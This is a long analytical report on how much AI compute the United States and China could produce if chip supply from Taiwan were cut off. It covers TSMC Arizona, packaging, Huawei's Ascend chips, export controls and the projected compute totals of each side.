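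Chip designers could respond by accepting worse packages. Nvidia might sell a version with one logic die instead of two, or with fewer stacks of memory, which more companies could assemble, though it would still have to redesign and test the chip. Packaging lines are easier to build than fabs because the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a logic die and doesn't require ASML's most advanced machines. Companies could plausibly add substantial packaging capacity in one to two years if governments treat the shortage as an emergency, but this is a guess.

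### Samsung, Intel and the memory makers

Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Taylor, Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer. Intel is expanding in Arizona and may build a $100 billion campus in Ohio. Jacobs reports that Intel agreed to give the US government a 10% stake in return for $8.9 billion in promised subsidies, and that Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. These sums show that Washington badly wants an alternative to TSMC, but they can't be used to estimate how many AI accelerators Samsung or Intel could make.

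Wei estimated that moving a design to another manufacturer takes about five years. The customer has to learn the new process, make test chips, work with the manufacturer to fix problems, and then wait for it to prepare capacity and increase production.

He has an obvious interest in making this sound hard, but *TSMC Risk* largely agrees with him, even though it argues that customers should support TSMC's rivals. The article, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, says that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and that customers have had little reason to try when they might end up with a worse chip from a less helpful supplier.

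A cutoff would change that calculation because Nvidia's alternative to Intel would be having no supplier. It would therefore accept low yields and high prices. It could also avoid waiting for new capacity by taking over production lines that already make other chips. The first useful supply might then arrive in two to three years, although the design work would still take time. Companies that had already made test chips with Samsung or Intel would have a large head start.

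Samsung and Intel might also find it easier to get machines. TSMC plans 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and ASML could sell the lithography machines meant for those sites to other customers, though they would still need buildings to put the machines in.

Memory looks like less of a problem as long as South Korea stays out of the war. HBM is scarce today, but if Taiwan stopped making accelerators, far fewer logic dies would need it, and Korean factories could probably supply all of them. However, SK Hynix relies on TSMC for the base die in its HBM4 stacks. Samsung makes its own, so buyers would have to get HBM4 from Samsung or use older memory.

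### Running Arizona without Taiwan

These estimates assume that the Arizona fab keeps running normally, which it might not. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people there, but much of its expertise remains in Taiwan. Engineers in Taiwan can reach another Taiwanese fab within hours, but to help Arizona they have to fly there or use video calls, and a blockade could stop the flights.

The Arizona fab would keep running at first. Its staff have run the 4-nanometre process in volume for two years, and most spare parts would keep arriving because the companies that make its machines are mainly American, Dutch and Japanese. Other supplies would be harder to replace. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 chip companies in Taiwan, ranging from design and mask-making to packaging and testing. A mask carries the pattern that a lithography machine prints, and every new chip design needs its own set. Without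 support from Taiwan, the Arizona fab's yield would probably fall as faults took longer to fix. Samsung and Intel also buy some materials from Taiwan.

New processes would be disrupted more. TSMC makes nearly all its 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, according to CNBC reporting relayed in UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*. Wei says a new generation takes five to seven years to develop and bring into volume production. The staff in Arizona might get the 3-nanometre fab working on their own if its machines were already in place, but the 2-nanometre fab would be much harder because few people outside Taiwan have run that process. TSMC's planned research centre in Arizona should eventually help, but it can't replace the teams in Taiwan yet.

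Production outside Taiwan therefore depends heavily on whether engineers could leave the island. A few hundred engineers with the right skills might be more useful in Phoenix than another empty fab. They would have time to leave during a slow crisis but might be trapped by a surprise attack. If Beijing gained control of TSMC without a war, it could forbid the company from helping its American plants.

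### Materials from China

American fabs also buy equipment and materials from China, which would have strong reason to stop selling to them in a war. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of these supplies at more than 5%. China also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors.

A fab missing 5% of the chemicals it needs could lose far more than 5% of its output, because it cannot simply leave a chemical out. *No Gas, No Chips* (Chris Miller and Carl Jackson, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes a specialty gas and chemical industry worth only about $5 billion a year that supports a trillion-dollar semiconductor industry. Production of the gases that leading-edge fabs need is heavily concentrated. ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips* explains that many of these gases are also toxic or explosive and that suppliers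 must purify them to extraordinary levels, so another factory cannot easily start making them in an emergency.

Miller and Jackson think self-sufficiency is unrealistic for the American chip industry. They recommend mineral reserves, some investment in new capacity, and alternative suppliers that fabs have approved in advance. A fab has to test a new gas before using it on wafers worth thousands of dollars each. These measures could greatly reduce China's leverage, but only if companies take them before a crisis. Japan has spent 15 years building a rare-earth supply that doesn't depend on China, according to reporting cited by the Stimson Center.

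China could also use the threat without carrying it out. Beijing has already restricted exports of germanium and of gallium, which is also used in semiconductors. Stockpiles might keep American fabs running through a few months of such restrictions. A long war would be much harder to prepare for, and TSMC's Arizona fabs could lose production even if all their engineers and machines were in place.

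### How long recovery would take

Estimates of recovery time differ so much partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Rivals catching up with TSMC | Unclear |
| 2 to 3 years | Building a new fab | Normal access to machines, engineers and materials |
| About 5 years | Moving a chip to another manufacturer and reaching volume | Ordinary commercial conditions |
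| 5 to 7 years | Developing a new process and reaching volume | TSMC's own teams do the work |
| 10 to 15 years | Replacing Taiwan's chip industry | Most of Taiwan's engineers and suppliers are lost |

The 20-month figure deserves little weight because its origin is unclear and it is shorter than the time TSMC itself needs to build a fab. At best, it might describe how far rivals' technology lags behind TSMC's. Even if a rival matched TSMC's best process in a few test chips, American AI developers would gain little without factories to make millions more.

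Wei gave the middle three figures to investors in 2026. He used the two-to-three-year figure in January to explain why TSMC's record spending this year would add almost no supply before 2028. All three figures apply to peacetime. In a crisis, governments could speed up permits and pay for round-the-clock construction, but every other chipmaker would be trying to hire the same builders and engineers.

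The longest estimates date from 2022, before TSMC made any chips in Arizona, and come from commentators rather than detailed models. They seem too pessimistic for AI accelerators, because restoring supply of one high-priority product would be a much smaller job than replacing all of Taiwan's output. But the commentators are right that engineers may take longer to replace than buildings. If Taiwan's engineers could not leave, the volume of AI chips might recover in five years without a return to TSMC's pace of improvement.

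### Washington's targets

Trump's promise that the US will have half the world's chip manufacturing by 2029 would require a much faster shift. Jacobs cites a projection that American capacity will grow by about 50% by 2030, which would still give the country only about 10% of global output. Both shares cover chips of every kind, so they can be compared directly.

The administration also has a 40% target, which sources describe differently. Jacobs says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States. Taiwan's government has called that "impossible". The Stimson Center says the goal is for domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. That would be much easier, although one working TSMC fab still falls far short of it.

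Lutnick has backed these targets by telling companies to buy half of their chips from American fabs or face 100% tariffs on imports that don't comply. In a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit to help them. Companies that build in the United States can avoid some tariffs.

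TSMC's plans suggest that this pressure is working, but far too slowly to meet Trump's target. The company intends to open five or six plants abroad over the next several years, compared with 13 in Taiwan. Wei has given no firm timetable for the extra $100 billion he promised Arizona in July, and says it depends on the market. TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion fab in Texas, but Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday* reports that it has told officials there the decision depends on a property tax break. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip project planned by Elon Musk's companies, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory.

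An American fab helps AI developers only if packaging capacity grows with it, which a target for the share of chips made in America doesn't measure.

### How much production would survive

The estimates below are rough calculations, not published forecasts. They assume a complete cutoff at the start of 2027 and give the AI compute that the United States and its allies could produce each year, as a share of the 30 million H100e sold in 2026. They leave out chips already in warehouses.

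| Year after the cutoff | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 10% |
| Second | 5% | 40% |
| Fifth | 25% | 150% |

Output in the first year depends almost entirely on packaging. The high estimate assumes that Intel and others adapt existing lines within about six months and then package everything that Arizona's first fab can make, which would be about a quarter of the 2026 rate for half a year. The low estimate assumes that the redesigned packages mostly fail and only small batches succeed.

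For the second year, the high estimate adds some production from the 3-nanometre fab and a little from Samsung. It assumes that TSMC's engineers in Arizona finish the 3-nanometre fab largely by themselves. The low estimate assumes that they don't, and that packaging lines still have difficulty handling the first fab's output.

By the fifth year, packaging should no longer be the main limit. The low estimate then equals the output of Arizona's first fab alone, running at full rate on AI chips. That could happen if a wider war damaged South Korea's factories, China withheld materials, and nobody could make the newer processes work. The high estimate assumes that two 3-nanometre fabs, in Arizona and Japan, each produce twice as much compute as Arizona's first fab, because newer chips provide more compute per wafer. It also assumes that Samsung and Intel together add about as much as the first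 fab.

The first-year range is much lower than Bloomberg Economics' estimate that 25% to 40% of advanced electronics output would survive, because most electronics depend less on Taiwan than AI accelerators do. Even a full recovery by the fifth year, as the high estimate suggests, would leave output far below its earlier trend. AI chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and two more years at that rate would have taken them to about six times their 2026 level.

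## What China could produce without Taiwan

China has a company for every main stage of making an AI chip. Huawei designs most of the accelerators, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes the logic dies, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) has begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three could keep working if supplies from Taiwan were cut off. But their output is small, and many of the chips Huawei sells today contain Korean memory or Taiwanese silicon, so its current production overstates what China could make alone.

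### Huawei's output in 2026

The 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 will come from 1.5 million Ascend chips, and Nvidia's 23 million H100e from 5.9 million chips. An average Ascend is therefore worth about 0.6 H100e and an average Nvidia chip about 3.9. The two disadvantages multiply:

Nvidia's advantage = 3.9 times as many chips × 6.6 times as much compute per chip ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. If Huawei made twice as many chips, Nvidia would still produce about 13 times as much compute.

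The number of Ascend chips is uncertain, and past forecasts have been too low. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that in June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000.

The effect of a cutoff depends on where the parts come from. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips by type of memory. The last column is calculated from Epoch's figures, with the 910C assigned what remains of the total after subtracting the other chips.

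| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 H100e |

Only about 500,000 of the 880,000 H100e use Chinese memory. The 910C also depends on Taiwan for its logic dies. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. Each 910C uses two, so that was enough for almost 1.5 million chips. McGuire suspects TSMC made most or even all of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips. Huawei's past sales are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can produce.

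### Memory

The most immediate limit is HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026. After that they will have only what Chinese factories make and what smugglers bring in.

CXMT was using 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But CXMT is starting from a very small base, and many of its first stacks will not work. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM this year as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and the ratio should fall to 11 by 2028.

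Huawei has partly worked around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A language model first processes a whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading much of its memory for each piece, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage and probably gave it something like LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which Huawei reserves for work that needs HBM.

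This would help China in a war because CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities. But the 950PR is specialised, so a country with mostly 950PRs would struggle with the second stage. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company wants to keep making chips this way, though Huawei could change its mind if HBM ran short enough.

### Old lithography machines and large dies

Even with more memory, Huawei would still have weak logic dies. Export controls stop SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. To make fine circuits with DUV, SMIC has to print a single layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment.

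SMIC's best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because SMIC's next process will increase density by only 20% and China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

Huawei nonetheless plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. If denser transistors supply a factor of 1.2, the remaining factor of 3.3 will have to come mostly from extra silicon in each package. China is better placed than the United States to do this packaging. Chinese firms such as JCET have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, whereas Arizona can make excellent logic dies but has almost nowhere to package them.

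Extra silicon brings back the problem of yield. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, then:

share of dies that work = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, a defect rate that leaves 70% of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip's dies working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The same calculation gives yields of about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 910C accelerator and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950, so the smaller die would produce about twice as much working silicon per wafer. The 70% is an assumption, and real yields are probably better because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. The higher yield of smaller dies is still probably why Huawei shrank its dies when it began to rely on SMIC. McGuire points out that the 950 has less computing power than the 910C it follows,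 which is unusual for a flagship chip and suggests that SMIC was struggling.

Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on top of another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first because they are small and run cool. The first Ascend AI chip to use it should arrive in 2030, too late for a war in the next few years.

### Software and large systems

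Ascend chips also perform worse in practice than their specifications indicate. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

Huawei's software could improve quickly if more people had to use it. Nvidia's is good partly because leading AI companies keep finding bugs in it, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei. So far they have chosen Nvidia whenever they could get it. A cutoff would force them to switch, which would probably improve Huawei's software more than any government programme, though the first year or two would be painful.

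Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and a version with 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. In the larger system, data moves quickly between neighbouring chips and more slowly between distant ones, so performance depends heavily on whether software can keep related work on nearby chips. Epoch AI considers linking chips the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, but says Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to check.

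Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimated in November that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese-made HBM, to reach just under 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main problem will have changed by then, because Nvidia's lead in memory will have shrunk from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times, while its lead in compute per gigabyte will have grown from 2.7 times to nine times. Multiplying the two leads gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The 2026 gap is much larger than 25 times because it excludes foreign HBM and the 950PR.

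Huawei looks better if memory bandwidth is the measure. On that basis its 2028 output would equal 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of Nvidia's.

The forecast for 2030 is much higher and much less certain. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese firms process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and put 30% of them into HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least 12 times its 2028 output. Epoch calls this optimistic, with good reason, since another estimate it cites puts China at 1.4 million wafers a month. Nvidia's 2028 output would still be about seven times Huawei's 2030 output.

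Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce, which implies a national total of around 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba all want to produce more, but they need memory too. Epoch assumes these companies will take more of CXMT's HBM, reducing Huawei's share from 75% to 65% by 2028. Until CXMT could supply everyone, their growth would come partly at Huawei's expense.

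Some forecasts are far more favorable to China. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) say that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies this year. They warn that without tighter controls, Huawei will be able to print enough to contest American leadership in AI.

The two forecasts are closer than they look because each Ascend 950 or 910C contains two logic dies. Epoch's 1.5 million chips would need 3 million dies, which is consistent with the other forecast of "millions". The disagreement is about whether Huawei can turn dies into finished accelerators. In 2025 SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. The chip estimate now looks too low, because foreign memory filled the gap. Die counts indicate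 China's potential output, but China will not reach it until CXMT catches up in HBM, which could take years.

In December 2025, McGuire tested a more generous assumption, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure was twice the highest public estimate at the time, and it matches Epoch's current estimate. Even under this assumption, Huawei's output fell from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

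These percentages compare Huawei with an Nvidia that still has TSMC. They are right for judging export controls in peacetime, but they would be of little use after a cutoff, when Nvidia would lose most of its own supply. A million H100e a year is only 1% of the 100 million Nvidia might make in 2028 with chips from Taiwan, but it would be a much larger share of what Arizona could supply.

### American controls after November 2026

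How much compute China would lose in a war depends on how much foreign compute it has when the war starts. In November 2026, the US government set out to reduce that amount sharply.

The US had been loosening its restrictions on chip exports to China. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, and a rule in January 2026 allowed sales case by case, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May the Commerce Department had cleared 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Alibaba had asked for roughly 950,000 and got 75,000.

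Beijing was also reluctant, and let in the first H200s only in August, under its own import licences. Tencent and ByteDance could each buy up to about 100,000 under their American licences but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then stopped all shipments, including those Washington had approved, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. If each chip cost about $30,000, Nvidia sold some 80,000 chips in those three months. A year of sales at that pace would have given China more than a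 third as much compute as Huawei will make in 2026.

The larger change came on 16 November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department issued a new rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note published on 2 December, calls it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

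The rule took effect on 19 November and closes three routes to foreign compute:

- **Renting.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.
- **Smuggling.** Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers.
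- **Foreign foundries.** TSMC and others can no longer clear a Chinese company's advanced chip themselves by checking that it falls below the American limits.

TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence, according to The Business Times' *TSMC reportedly tightens China AI chip curbs*. Some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect. They will now generally have to wait for capacity at SMIC or use processes of 28 nanometres or older, which can't produce a competitive accelerator.

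Beijing's own proposal to keep Chinese designs out of foreign foundries would have a similar effect. China's Commerce Ministry consulted companies about it in July, according to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports*. The ministry's stated worry was Chinese technology passing into Western hands, and it had not yet made a final decision. By the end of November, Washington had itself blocked much of Chinese designers' access to those foundries. Designers who lose TSMC in peacetime have time to adapt their chips to SMIC's process, which they wouldn't have in a war.

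ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the American rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could move its work from Malaysia to Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could claim that exemption for much of its computing.

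Rhodium Group modelled two scenarios. In one, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the other, the United States enforces the new rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows what the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms would be in each scenario.

| Path | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
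|---|---|---|---|
| A deal on rented compute | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects something between the two paths. Neither includes a war, but strict enforcement, like a cutoff, would leave China with little except its own chips. By 2030 the lead under strict enforcement could be 17 or 5, depending mainly on how well Chinese factories do, so their progress would matter more than any further restrictions Washington could impose.

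### What a war would take away

A war would cut off several foreign supplies at once, though chips already in China would keep working.

| What China uses now | Size | After a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia chips | Perhaps 80,000 in the quarter to October, then none | None |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100e through 2025 | Little or no new supply |
| Foreign HBM | Over 40% of Huawei's compute in 2026 | Whatever is left in storage |
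| Servicing of imported chipmaking machines | Several hundred DUV machines | Probably stops |
| Rented compute abroad | About 1.2 million H100e suitable for frontier training | Could stop within days |
| SMIC and CXMT | About 500,000 H100e of Huawei's output in 2026 | Keep working unless attacked |

Legal sales would be the smallest loss because they have already stopped, though they could resume. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia had sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would have gained more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If China bought freely for a few years before a war, it would start with a much larger stock of chips, but its developers would have had less reason to learn to use Huawei's.

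Smuggling has mattered more. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, though its count of openly owned chips implies slightly more. Most have come through Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were the world's third, fourth, fifth and eighth largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. A cutoff would shrink this trade even without enforcement, because there would be far fewer new Nvidia chips to divert. Smugglers could still move used ones, at very high prices.

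ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute makes up a fifth of all the compute Chinese companies use and a third of their compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Rented compute is the easiest kind to lose in a crisis. Most of the overseas capacity that analysts can trace to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. The US government could press the owners to cut those tenants off, and would hardly need new legal powers.

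The loss would fall on China's best developers. Ryan Fedasiuk, in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the model that alarmed Washington in July, on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Kimi K3 is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers can keep up on Chinese hardware. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot, the company's major releases might come more than a year apart without overseas compute, instead of about six months.

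The effect on China's own factories is harder to predict. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to restrict servicing of the DUV machines China already has, and the allies would almost certainly do so in a war. SMIC's engineers could do routine maintenance and take parts from spare machines. But printing the same layer several times requires very precise alignment, so yields would probably fall well before the machines stopped working. SMIC would also need new sources of photoresist, because this light-sensitive coating used in lithography comes largely from Japan. Nobody outside China knows how much of these supplies it has stored.

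### How much China would make after a cutoff

Like those for the United States and its allies, the figures below are rough calculations that assume a complete cutoff at the start of 2027 and give output as a share of the 30 million H100e sold in 2026. They also assume that China loses its foreign memory, machine servicing and smuggled chips, and they exclude anything it might gain from TSMC's factories or from a settlement.

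| Year after the cutoff | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 million H100e (2%) | 1.5 million (5%) |
| Second | 1 million (3%) | 3 million (10%) |
| Fifth | 2 million (7%) | 20 million (67%) |

The baseline estimate of China's output in the first year is about 1.2 million H100e. Huawei could make roughly half of that with Chinese HBM, if its output in 2027 falls midway between Epoch's figures for 2026 and 2028. Chips like the 950PR would add almost 400,000 at this year's rate, and other Chinese designers could make about 200,000 with the rest of CXMT's HBM. The low estimate halves the total to allow for machine failures and material shortages. The high estimate assumes that nothing breaks and that Huawei doubles its output of chips with phone-type memory.

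The same method gives about 1.9 million for the second year, because CXMT should have much more HBM by then. The low estimate is again about half that. To reach 3 million, Huawei would have to double its output of the simpler chips again, and developers would have to find uses for them.

The range is so wide by the fifth year because nobody knows whether China could expand its factories without foreign machines. If it couldn't, output might stay near 2 million. The high estimate is roughly the top of Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, delayed by a year, plus a little from other designers. Epoch's case was not designed for a war, and it requires an enormous expansion of memory production, for which Chinese toolmakers would have to supply most of the equipment. These toolmakers have strong government backing and a captive market, but they have never had to equip the whole industry alone.

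## The US and Chinese compute totals after a cutoff

A simple sum shows how long America's sevenfold lead in AI compute might last if Taiwan's chips stopped at the start of 2027:

compute in year t = stock at the cutoff + everything added since − chips that have failed

China catches up when its total compute equals that of the US. The totals below are this report's own calculations, based on published estimates, and at first they leave out failures.

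### What each side would start with

Companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 and will probably sell another 30 million in 2026. Epoch AI found that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and 10% in China. If those shares apply to all 50 million H100e, the United States would start with 36 million and China with 5 million.

The figure of 5 million H100e for China is probably too high. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to New York Times reporting quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. Adding Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips and the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese designers should produce in 2026 gives just under 3 million, before counting this year's imports and smuggling. The difference hardly matters, because starting China at 3 million instead of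 5 million delays the catch-up by two months or less, as long as Chinese output is growing at a decent rate.

Some of the 36 million American H100e would not be running yet. The industry shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. If quarterly shipments grow 2.5-fold in a year, about 11 million will ship in the last quarter of 2026, perhaps 8 million of them for the United States. American data centres would therefore keep adding compute for a few months after the last shipment, as workers installed chips that had already arrived.

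But some of those chips might never arrive. Epoch AI counts a chip as sold when its designer delivers it to the immediate customer. That customer can be a server assembler, and many assemblers are in Taiwan. If a third of the last quarter's American chips were still in Taiwan when the ports closed, the United States would start with about 33 million H100e.

The calculation also leaves out the roughly 9 million H100e in other countries. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, so American developers could probably keep using much of that compute.

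### When the totals would meet

Without Taiwan, China could make about 1.2 million H100e in the first year, on the baseline estimate given earlier. Suppose its output then multiplies by g every year, while the United States adds a fixed amount, a. In millions of H100e:

Chinese total after t years = 5 + 1.2 × (g^t − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

US total after t years = 36 + a × t

If Chinese output stays flat, the Chinese total is 5 + 1.2 × t. The table shows how long China would take to match the American total. An American supply of 3 million a year is the high estimate for the first year after a cutoff, and 7.5 million is what Arizona's first fab might support if it made only AI chips and all of them could be packaged.

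| Chinese output | US adds nothing | US adds 3 million a year | US adds 7.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 26 years | Never | Never |
| Grows by half each year | 6½ years | Nearly 8 years | Just over 9 years |
| Doubles each year | Nearly 5 years | Just over 5 years | 6 years |

In the bottom left entry, China's yearly additions double each year. It adds 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 million over the first four years, or 18 million in all, which brings its total to 23 million. It adds another 19.2 million in the fifth year and passes 36 million about two-thirds of the way through that year.

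Raising American production from zero to 7.5 million a year delays China's catch-up by little more than a year if Chinese output doubles annually, and by almost three years if Chinese output grows by half annually.

China's growth rate is therefore the most important number here and the least certain. Five years of doubling would bring China close to the high estimate of 20 million H100e in the fifth year, but the low estimate for that year is only 2 million. At the lower growth rate, about 14% a year, China would need about 12 years to catch up even if the United States never added another chip.

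American output would also change. The next table uses the earlier low and high estimates for production outside Taiwan and production in China, and assumes steady growth between years two and five.

| Production after the cutoff | US total after five years | Chinese total after five years | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low for the US, high for China | 53 million | 46 million | 1.1 to 1 |
| High for both | 144 million | 46 million | 3 to 1 |
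| Low for both | 53 million | 11 million | 5 to 1 |
| High for the US, low for China | 144 million | 11 million | 13 to 1 |

In the worst case for the United States, China would be adding 20 million H100e a year by the end of 2031, while the United States would be adding 7.5 million. China's total would match the US total around the middle of 2032. In the other three cases, the United States would still have a comfortable lead.

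These totals count everything US allies make as American supply, which is generous. If the United States got only its usual 72%, its worst-case total would fall to 48 million, still slightly above China's.

### Losing the growth and keeping the lead

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, roughly doubling each year. If the rest of the industry kept pace, the American stock would grow from 36 million H100e to about 176 million by the end of 2028. After a cutoff, it would reach only 38 to 51 million. The United States would lose between 89% and 98% of its expected growth over those two years.

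China would have 7 to 10 million H100e on the same date. The American lead would then be between 4 to 1 and 8 to 1.

A cutoff could therefore wreck the plans of every American AI company and still leave the United States far ahead of China in compute. Pessimists about the American lead point to the lost growth, while optimists point to the ratio of US to Chinese compute, so they often don't address each other's arguments. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right that American AI would lose most of its chip supply. But China could overtake the United States only years later, and only if its chip factories did very well. For anyone who expects AGI by 2029, the ratio in 2028 probably matters more than who would be ahead in 2032.

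A single American developer could also keep increasing its compute for a while without new chips by taking a larger share of existing ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 20% to 30% of the compute running worldwide. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see on social media.

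OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100e, more than all Chinese companies openly owned. Its compute has grown about fourfold a year, which would give it nearly 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. The American stock could in principle support one more year of growth at that pace, but OpenAI would then be using about three-quarters of the country's AI compute, leaving the rest for its competitors.

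### A later cutoff, or a shorter one

If the cutoff came later, both countries would have more compute when it happened. The next table assumes that Chinese output follows the same path whenever the cutoff comes, starting from 1.2 million H100e in 2027, and that the United States adds no compute after the cutoff.

| Cutoff at the start of | US stock | China draws level if its output doubles each year | If it grows by half each year |
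|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 36 million | Late 2031 | Mid-2033 |
| 2028 | 81 million | Start of 2033 | Mid-2035 |
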